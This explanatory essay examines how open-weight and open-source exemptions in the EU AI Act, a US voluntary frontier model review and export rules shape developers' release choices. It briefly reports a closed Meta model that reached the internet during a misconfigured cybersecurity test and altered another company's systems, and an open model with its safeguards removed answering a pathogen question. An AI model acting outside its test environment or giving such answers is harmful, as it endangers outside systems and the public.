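# Regulatory exemptions based on how AI models are released, and the incentives they create for developers

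## What a release-based exemption is and how it could change a developer's choice

A release-based exemption frees a developer from some legal duties for an AI model because of how the developer releases it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lifts several documentation duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) if the developer publishes them under a free and open-source licence. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that a voluntary US federal review of new frontier models leaves out open-weight models by US companies. China has drafted an export catalogue that relates to AI models. Such provisions raise a question familiar from banking and chemicals regulation, which is whether firms switch to a way of doing business because it carries fewer duties.

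### Ways of releasing a model

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. After training, a developer can keep the model internal, offer hosted access to it, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The choice among these options is the release modality. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through a website or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). A model available only through hosted access is closed, while one with published weights is open-weight. Firms often combine the two approaches by selling a hosted service for a model whose weights they also publish.

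An open-weight model need not be open source. An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share the model, but many downloadable models come with narrower terms. Li (李, 2026), in *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* on the Chinese site IT168, noted that the licence of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, requires companies that sell model services and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate separately. DeepSeek V4, Li also noted, has the permissive MIT licence. People also disagree about how much else a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, asks for.

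The clearest difference between the options is revenue. The developer of a closed model is its only seller or chooses who else can sell it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, closed models took close to 80% of usage and nearly 96% of revenue between May and September 2025, according to MIT Sloan's account of research by Nagle and Yue. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can sell the same model, and the cost of renting chips limits what anyone can charge for it. The developer still has something to sell, though. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that customers mostly buy a service, with tools, servers and contractual guarantees around the model, none of which come with a published file.

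Running a service is expensive, though, and publishing a model's weights can reduce that expense. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) describe a developer that gives up usage fees, gains reputation instead, and shifts much of the hosting cost to its users. Moonshot's experience shows why that might appeal. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) pointed out that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines. Adoption is also valuable in itself. A Meta employee interviewed for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) spoke of getting the company's Llama models onto other firms' phones, glasses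 and medical devices.

A developer that releases a model openly gives up control of it permanently. A hosted provider can watch for abuse, cut off a user or repair a fault for everyone at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one, and that its repairs to an open model work only if the people running copies choose to install them.

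### Carve-outs and the reasons for them

Any law on AI needs a scoping rule, a test that determines whom the law covers. The test can be based on how a model is released, or on training compute, revenue or measured capability. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires developers to publish a protocol for catastrophic risk if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenues above $500 million, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). A carve-out instead removes some or all duties from products or actors that the law would otherwise cover.

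One of the two reasons supporters usually give for exempting open models is that openness already provides the transparency that the duties are meant to achieve. This reasoning appears in the AI Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that set out the reasons for its articles. Under *Recital 102*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, an openly licensed model counts as highly transparent once its developer has published the weights, the architecture and information on usage. Supporters therefore see little reason to require a technical file on a model that anyone can download and examine.

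The transparency argument for an exemption covers only what an open release reveals. Recital 104 of the EU AI Act states that an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer trained on or how it respected copyright, so the duties on those two points remain. The recital also does not treat openness as a sufficient reason to exempt models with systemic risk, the Act's strictest tier. One could also argue that transparency is a poor reason to waive a test before release, because outsiders can test public weights for dangerous abilities only after the weights are out.

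The other reason is that small or unpaid developers cannot meet the requirements. Six organisations, including GitHub, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, made this argument to EU lawmakers in 2023 in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They argued that a quality management system needs staff who know the law, which volunteer projects lack, and that collaborators who borrow time on someone else's computing cluster cannot measure its energy use. A developer that is not a legal entity may also have no one to keep its documentation for ten years. EleutherAI itself was an informal group of volunteers for almost three years.

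This is a good argument for sparing volunteers, but how a model is released is only a rough way to identify them. Large companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish weights, while a five-person start-up may sell a closed model. EU legislators partly addressed this by applying different rules to components that are sold or otherwise monetised, except in transactions between microenterprises, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 103* sets out. The six organisations had proposed rules closer to their own reasoning, with basic duties for every foundation model in service or on the market and heavier duties only for models that a company deploys commercially or that cross some threshold.

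### Four ways to respond

Halden, a hypothetical company with sixty employees, sells access to its general-purpose language model through an API. A new law imposes duties on such models but exempts those whose developers publish the weights under an open-source licence.

Halden could publish its weights. That would be a real change in release modality, because a competitor could host the model the next day. Regulatory arbitrage means changing the form of an activity to escape a rule while its substance stays much the same, so a genuine open release hardly qualifies. If the legislature wanted more open models, the exemption would have produced one. The release looks more like arbitrage if almost nobody can use what Halden publishes. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways to obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose, including open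 releases that most of the market can't use because they cost too much to run or need special hardware.

Now suppose that Halden had published its weights long ago, under a licence that excludes large commercial users. To gain the exemption, it could delete that clause, or keep it and call the model open source anyway, which is open-washing. Either way, only the licence or the label changes, so the number of downloadable models stays the same. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) likewise treats technical openness and the licence fee as separate variables. Halden would probably give up less by changing its licence than by releasing weights. It can set different terms for its next model, and the clause may not have protected much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which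 their licence prohibited.

Halden might also avoid the duties by changing when or where it operates. It might hurry to release its model before the duties start, or launch everywhere except in the EU. It might also move just one stage of the work, such as training. Yew and colleagues note that EU copyright law may not apply to training done abroad, which gives a firm a reason to train there and sell the model in Europe.

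Halden could instead leave the model unchanged and try to persuade the regulator that its licence, including the restrictive clause, counts as open source. The 2023 paper was partly an effort of this kind, since it called for legislators to define AI components and confirm that placing open-source components in a public repository triggers no duties. Commercial interests are often apparent in such campaigns. In July 2026, 25 US companies and organisations signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Lü (吕, 2026) observed in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Nvidia, which signed, sells more chips as open models spread, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not sign, earn their money from closed models. A firm's lobbying shows what it wants from the law, but not how it would release its models if the lobbying failed.

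### What would show that a rule caused a change

Suppose Halden publishes its model's weights a month after the exemption takes effect. Whether the exemption caused this depends on what Halden would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

Let C be everything Halden expects to gain from keeping the model closed, O everything it expects to gain from publishing the weights, and K the cost of the duties. If the duties apply to all models, Halden pays K either way and picks the larger of C and O. With the exemption, it pays K only if it keeps the model closed, so it compares C − K with O. The exemption changes Halden's choice from closed to open only when C exceeds O by less than K. The figures below are invented and are in millions of euros.

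| Developer | C (closed) | O (open) | K (duties) | Choice if duties apply to all | Choice with carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, light duties | 6 | 5 | 0.4 | closed | closed |
| Halden, heavy duties | 6 | 5 | 1.5 | closed | open |
| Halden, strong reasons to open | 6 | 6.5 | 1.5 | open | open |
| Volunteer group | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | no release | open |

A count of releases after the exemption would show three open models in these examples, but only the version of Halden facing heavy duties switched because of the exemption. The version with strong reasons to open saves €1.5 million on a release it already planned. The duties would have prevented the volunteer group's release, so the exemption made it possible. This is the effect expected under the argument about burdens, not avoidance.

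Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance with the AI Act, which gives a rough idea of the size of K. An open-source exemption would save only part of that, though the full amount could determine a small firm's choice between open and closed release. The full amount would be less than 0.2% of Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which Taboga puts at about $300 million in June 2026. The exemption would change the choice of a developer that size only if it were almost indifferent between open and closed, or if the duties also brought delay, disclosure or legal exposure that it feared more than the paperwork.

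Developers also have many reasons to publish weights that are unrelated to regulation, even though leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to explain why firms do this, using data on 95 open models from five owners between July 2023 and October 2025. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. On their account, the rest of the motive is future benefit: outside developers build on an open model, and the owner learns from their work and makes a better next model that attracts more users. The estimate calls for some caution because Jamison and Yu inferred the costs of openness from firms' choices rather than observing them. Their equations also have no term for regulation, so any saving from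 an exemption would be counted under the other motives. Still, the study offers a workable explanation of open releases that doesn't depend on an exemption.

The trend also predates the rules. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that open-weight models and the organisations that make them have multiplied faster than their closed equivalents since 2023, whereas the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only on 2 August 2025. Firms may have acted in anticipation of the duties, so the exemption could still have had an effect. OpenAI published its gpt-oss open-weight models on 5 August, three days after the duties began to apply. The exemption may have encouraged that release, but Taboga reads it as part of the US companies' answer to open-weight competition after DeepSeek R1. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

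Better evidence comes from comparing developers that an exemption covers with developers that it doesn't. If the two groups changed in parallel before the exemption and diverged afterwards, a general trend is unlikely to explain the gap. Bunching, an unusual cluster of firms just on the exempt side of a threshold, also suggests that the exemption influenced their choices, because firms rarely have ordinary commercial reasons to stop at a number in a statute. It is also some evidence of influence if a developer removes exactly the licence clause that a regulator has just declared disqualifying. Little evidence of this kind existed for the AI Act when Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025. They found hardly any documented avoidance and relied mostly on precedents from other fields.

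The existing evidence comes in several forms. Formal models such as that of Qiu and colleagues identify the conditions under which an exemption would change a developer's choice, but they don't show how many real developers meet those conditions. Records of releases and licences show what firms did but not why. For example, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, suggests that publishers report little on compliance partly because they rely, perhaps wrongly, on the open-source exception. But publishers who had never heard of the Act would also report little. Tests of open and closed models and records of incidents instead help show how much safety an exemption gives up if developers do respond to it.

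Exemptions in finance and chemicals have been in place long enough for economists to compare exempt and non-exempt firms, but AI lacks such measurements. The comparisons show that firms can respond to an exemption, and sometimes how strongly. They apply only partly to AI, because a company that reorganises on paper to escape a rule can usually reorganise again when the rule changes, whereas a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot undo the release.

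## The EU AI Act: what releasing a model openly exempts a developer from

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the product of training, and a system is a finished application that contains one, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Both sets of rules favour open release. Articles 2(12) and 25(4) help people who publish open-source systems and components, while a company that publishes an open-source general-purpose model saves work mainly through Articles 53(2) and 54(6).

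### What the Act exempts

Article 2(12) looks like the most generous exemption, but it covers only AI systems. It takes systems under free and open-source licences out of the Act entirely, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job. Article 5 bans some uses of AI, and Article 50 requires disclosure, for instance that a picture is synthetic. General-purpose models have their own chapter and a separate exemption, so Halden, the imaginary sixty-person developer, couldn't use Article 2(12) to escape its duties for a model.

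Article 25(4) covers suppliers to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A company that sells this software usually builds it from other people's models and tools, and it must agree in writing with each supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. A supplier that publishes a tool or component under a free and open-source licence needs no such agreement, unless it is a general-purpose model. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library for cleaning data is therefore exempt, but Halden would need agreements whatever its licence. It is unclear how Halden could reach one with a company that downloaded the weights without contacting it.

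The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept general-purpose models outside this exemption. It also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. That paragraph and most of the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The duties for general-purpose models are in Article 53(1), and they fall on the provider, normally the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, a provider must:

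- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders' opt-outs;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

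Article 53(2) lifts the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain.

Article 54 (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before launching a model. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Article 54(6) exempts providers of openly licensed models from this requirement. Only foreign developers benefit, and some may value this exemption more than the relief from documentation, because they avoid paying for a local agent who would have to report suspected violations.

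Neither exemption covers a model with systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which could reach widely or spread harm through the many products that contain them. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Publishing a model's weights is no substitute for any of these duties, so it makes sense that openness alone does not exempt a provider from them.

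That reasoning fits the safety duties better than the documentation duties, which also apply in full at the top tier even though public weights are as informative above the threshold as below it. The most likely explanation is that weights reveal little about how a developer trained and tested a model, and regulators need to know this once the model could do serious harm.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also set a lower boundary. A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a typical figure for a model with a billion parameters. Halden would normally have no Article 53 duties for a model below that threshold, whatever its licence. The exemptions therefore matter mostly for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations.

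Some volunteers may not need the exemptions. The duties for models apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. A purely non-commercial project may therefore not be subject to them, whatever its licence, though the European Commission intends to assess such cases individually.

### Which releases count as open

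The Commission issued its guidelines about two weeks before the model duties began to apply in August 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that interprets the exemption more broadly risks enforcement action. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines after a developer has relied on them in publishing its weights.

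A developer qualifies for the exemption only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Access must be free of charge and open to anyone interested. The developer may verify users for security reasons, provided it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It may also require attribution and require people who redistribute the model to use the same or comparable terms.

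The European Commission says a licence does not qualify if, for example, it limits use to non-commercial or research purposes, bans redistribution, requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of monthly users, or requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Transparency alone can't justify these exclusions, because anyone can examine the weights of a model under a non-commercial licence as closely as those of an MIT-licensed model. The exclusions make more sense given another purpose that the Commission cites from the Act's recitals, the contribution of open models to research, innovation and economic growth. A start-up can't build a business on a model that it may not use commercially. A user limit doesn't affect small firms at first, but it restricts them if they grow past it, and it lets the developer charge its largest users while giving the model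 away to everyone else.

Charging in this way also counts as monetisation, which is a separate ground for losing the exemption. The Commission considers a model monetised if its developer asks for payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale, requires users to buy support to get access, or makes the model available only through a website that charges or shows advertisements. Requiring users' personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the developer processes the data strictly for security. The Kimi K3 licence would probably disqualify the model on this ground, because it requires large sellers of model services to negotiate separate terms.

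The rules on monetisation still allow developers to sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version of the model, as long as everyone can use the published model freely without buying anything. Halden could therefore release its weights under the MIT licence, continue to sell API access to the same model and probably keep the exemption.

Safety clauses are harder to judge. The European Commission permits terms that restrict use in areas with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria, but elsewhere in the same guidelines it rules out any restriction on use beyond attribution and sharing on comparable terms. A clause against building weapons would presumably be allowed, but an acceptable-use policy that also forbids something like competing with the developer probably would not.

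Besides choosing a suitable licence, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. The developer would otherwise have to give much of this to companies that build on the model, so the exemption in Article 53(2) saves less work than it seems to.

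The developer does not have to publish its training data or code. The EU's test is therefore stricter about the licence than about what the developer releases, and many models could pass it without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, criticises the Act's wording for interpreting open source narrowly.

### One model released in four ways

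Suppose that Halden, a developer based outside the EU, trains a language model with 10^24 operations. It can (a) sell access through an API, (b) publish the weights under a licence that bars commercial use, or (c) publish them under the MIT licence and ask for no payment. In case (d), Halden releases a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations on the same terms as in (c).

| Duty | (a) Paid API | (b) Open weights, restrictive licence | (c) Open weights, free licence | (d) Free licence, above 10^25 operations |
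|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | yes | no | yes |
| EU representative (foreign providers only) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities | yes | yes | yes | yes |
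| Written agreement with makers of high-risk systems that use the model (from December 2027 at the earliest) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Notification to the Commission that the model has passed the threshold | no | no | no | yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | no | no | no | yes |

Halden has the same obligations whether it publishes the weights under a restrictive licence or offers the model through an API. Developers usually give up less by changing a licence than by releasing weights, so the exemption encourages permissive licences much more strongly than new open releases.

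The free licence exempts Halden from documentation duties and from appointing a representative. None of these duties would require Halden to make its model safer or hold back a release. An EU-based developer gains even less from the exemption, because it doesn't need a representative anyway.

Above 10^25 operations, Halden has the same duties whether it publishes the weights or sells access, but publishing may make them harder to meet. A provider must keep assessing and reducing a model's risks throughout the model's life, which is harder without control over the copies in use. The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall would do little about copies people have already saved.

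Crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations also adds five rows of duties in the table for a freely licensed model, compared with two for a closed one. This gives an open developer an extra reason to keep its training just below the threshold. One legal way to do so is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Under the guidelines, the operations used to train the larger model don't count towards the small model's total, but those used to generate private synthetic data for it do.

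A developer whose model passes the threshold can also try to regain the exemption by arguing to the Commission that the model, despite the computing power used to train it, does not match the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, so the argument should become easier for a developer whose open model is well behind the leaders. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

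Keeping a model internal may not exempt its developer from the Act's duties. If Halden used the model only in-house, but for processes essential to a product it sells, the European Commission would consider the model to be on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies against assuming that in-house models are out of scope. Halden's licence could instead clearly exclude the EU, as some licences do. A company that then built the model into a product for the EU market would become the model's provider and take on the duties.

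### Costs and fines

The exemption would save a developer only part of the compliance costs of up to €400,000 that Yew and colleagues cite. The developer would still have to pay for the copyright policy and the training summary, and would have to write the usage information anyway.

The fines can be far larger. A provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for every company with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, that is a year and a half of turnover and more than 37 times the €400,000. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council reduced some penalties for small mid-cap companies, which have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. For various other breaches of the Act, these companies now face a maximum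 of either a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower instead of whichever is higher. The article on fines for general-purpose models did not change.

These are maximums, and the Commission can set a fine far below them. For instance, it may treat a developer's commitments under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the model duties, as a mitigating factor. Even with the exemption, a developer whose licence is fully open can be fined for failing to publish a training summary. A developer that wrongly relies on the exemption could lack the technical documentation, the information for companies building on its model and the representative that the Act requires.

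A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer with an unusual licence to prepare the documentation anyway, which would eliminate the saving. Adopting a standard licence such as MIT avoids most of this doubt. For a developer that already publishes weights, that legal certainty may matter more than the hours saved on documentation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the model duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so developers of older models with restrictive licences still have time to decide whether to change those licences. The Commission's capacity is also limited, since the unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement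 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty and reports that some of the requests were aimed especially at providers that had not published a training summary.

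An open licence would not have excused a developer from any of this. The copyright policy and training summary are required for every general-purpose model, and the additional safety questions went to developers in a tier where the exemption does not apply. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

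The omnibus left Articles 2(12), 53 and 54 unchanged but added another rule where the form of release matters. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. Open-source systems are not exempt, but under one of the omnibus's recitals, a provider's duties when people get round its safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, with open-source release given as an example. A provider that runs its own platform may have to follow up reports of misuse, while one that has published its system has fewer options and so effectively has to do less after release.

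The AI Office does not appear to have decided yet whether any particular open model qualifies for the exemption. A complaint may lead to the first decision, since companies that build on general-purpose models can report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). For example, a developer might call its model open source but release it without documentation and under a licence that limits the number of users. A company that needs the documentation for its own product would have good reason to complain, and the AI Office would then have to consider whether the licence was open enough to exempt the developer from providing it.

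## The United States: federal review and export controls that apply to closed models

Congress has not passed a law like the EU's AI Act. Federal policy on the most capable models relies mainly on voluntary review before release and export controls, both of which largely exclude open-weight models. State laws and bills in Congress mostly define their scope by criteria other than how a model is released.

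### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump signed the executive order behind the review on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, one notable change reduced the maximum time the government could examine a model before the developer shared it with others. The draft allowed 90 days and the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14.

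The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development would be covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it before everyone else. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

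The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Its benchmark concerns what a model can do, so an open-weight model with enough hacking ability could have been covered. The distinction first appeared in the framework, which officials presented to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

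Three unnamed people told Axios that the White House does not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*), so almost everything known about its contents comes from anonymous sources. In Axios' *Scoop*, several of these sources described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework apparently does not clearly define the last two criteria. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

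The exclusion is the best supported of these details. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports it, citing three people, and later reports by other outlets agree. But the wording is secret, so outsiders can't tell what "closed-source" covers. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could choose to submit a model.

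Axios is the only source for the limits on access during the review. Its sources said that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that already uses an unreleased model in its own work could lose much of its access for a month. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the review more likely to delay a launch because less of it would overlap with the last stages of development.

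A definition based on closed models is awkward to apply before release, when every model is still internal. Reviewers can only rely on the developer's stated release plans. None of the reports explains what happens if a developer announces an open release and then changes its mind, or sells hosted access for some months before publishing the weights.

The framework was still secret on 9 September. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish it. Smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Officials can change an unpublished, voluntary document without announcing it, so accounts from August and September may not describe the framework as it stands in December.

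### The arguments over leaving open models out

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) compares two Meta models. Muse Spark 1.1, which is closed, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing 1.1 but not 1.2 merely because Meta has made a different business decision about the weights.

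The comparison is convincing on the models' abilities, because Meta's plans for the weights don't affect what a model can do while it is still on Meta's servers. If anything, those plans make an early test more valuable, because Meta could not undo the release of 1.2. The breach is weaker evidence for a federal review, because it happened during a safety test and a government review just before release would not necessarily have prevented it. Nobody outside government knows whether these models would cross the NSA's classified threshold.

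The exclusion also lets the developer of a highly capable model avoid the review by publishing the weights. The incentive to do so depends on how much revenue the review would cost. A 30-day delay costs about 8% of a model's revenue if the model earns its money over a year before a better one replaces it, and about a third if it stays competitive for only three months. These are upper estimates, since a company can plan for the review. Publishing the weights, by contrast, lets other companies sell the model for the whole of its life. A leading lab would rarely accept that to avoid a month's wait, particularly as it can decline to take part in the review.

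MacCarthy calls the framework voluntary in name only, since the government could respond to a refusal with export controls or some other intervention. If that is right, the exclusion is worth more than a month's revenue to a developer. It would still matter most to companies with other reasons to publish their models, such as Meta, and least to those that depend on revenue from hosted access.

Critics disagree about whom the exclusion favours. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said it could give Chinese open-source companies a boost, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Nolan also reports that open developers fear the opposite, that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. A bank or hospital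 might well do so, but it would need to know that a model had passed, and it is unclear whether companies may advertise a review whose rules are secret.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, gives the fullest defence of the exclusion in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). A closed developer controls one particular model, its safeguards and the servers it runs on, so a review can examine what customers will use. Once a developer publishes weights, other people retrain the model, compress it and connect it to tools, producing thousands of variants. Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original could be out of date within days and still give users false confidence.

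Variants of a model may become more capable than the original, so a passed test should not be treated as lasting approval. That possibility makes testing the original more important, because every variant starts with the original's abilities. If the original can already break into well-defended systems, the government would want to know before anyone can download it.

A related objection is that checking an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy cites an open-weight Chinese model that, with its safeguards removed, answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but only the developer of a closed model can still step in when they do. A better reply is that the order's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so reviewers could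 test an open model without its safeguards, as some people will run it.

Oktenli also warns that reviews favour large companies, which can afford the legal costs. The framework already protects most small developers without the open-model exclusion, because it reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it. Halden would probably have nothing to submit whether or not it published its weights. The exclusion therefore matters mainly to developers of very capable models, few of whom are small. Oktenli concludes that capability should trigger scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with an exclusion that applies however capable the model is.

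Others defend the exclusion by arguing that a voluntary scheme can't bind Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the open models from Moonshot and Alibaba. This explains why the framework doesn't cover Chinese models, but American companies also publish weights, and they could volunteer just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. Competition is a stronger reason for the exclusion, because some users would switch if American open models faced delays that Chinese ones did not. Just Security published the argument that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. A review of up to 30 days is a much smaller burden than a shutdown, so its effect would presumably be smaller too.

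MacCarthy would address the problem of Chinese models by requiring every model to comply before it can enter the US market. That would require a mandatory system, which the order does not authorise. The government could enforce a ban against American cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face. This would keep most businesses from using a banned model, but it would not stop an attacker who had saved a copy or could find one abroad. The administration has considered narrower measures against Chinese models, including making American hosts liable for security breaches and adding developers to the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations.

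The exclusion may also be temporary. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models to the review. This answers part of the criticism, because the government could extend the review if open models caught up with the best closed ones. The extension would cover only later releases, however, so a developer with a capable open model nearly ready would have a reason to release it before the rules change.

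### Published information in export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, an exemption far older than the debate about AI, excludes unclassified software or technology from the EAR, with some exceptions, once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination.

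Weights that anyone can download and pass on would normally meet this test, but a model behind an API would not, however many people use it, because users receive only its outputs. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer would lose its exemption if its licence forbade commercial use, even if anyone could redistribute the weights. Those weights might still count as published in the United States. A ban on redistribution would probably disqualify the model in both places.

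In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first export controls on AI models. The rule, described in National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS would normally have approved exports to a list of allied countries and refused them elsewhere. Published weights were exempt, however much compute was used in training.

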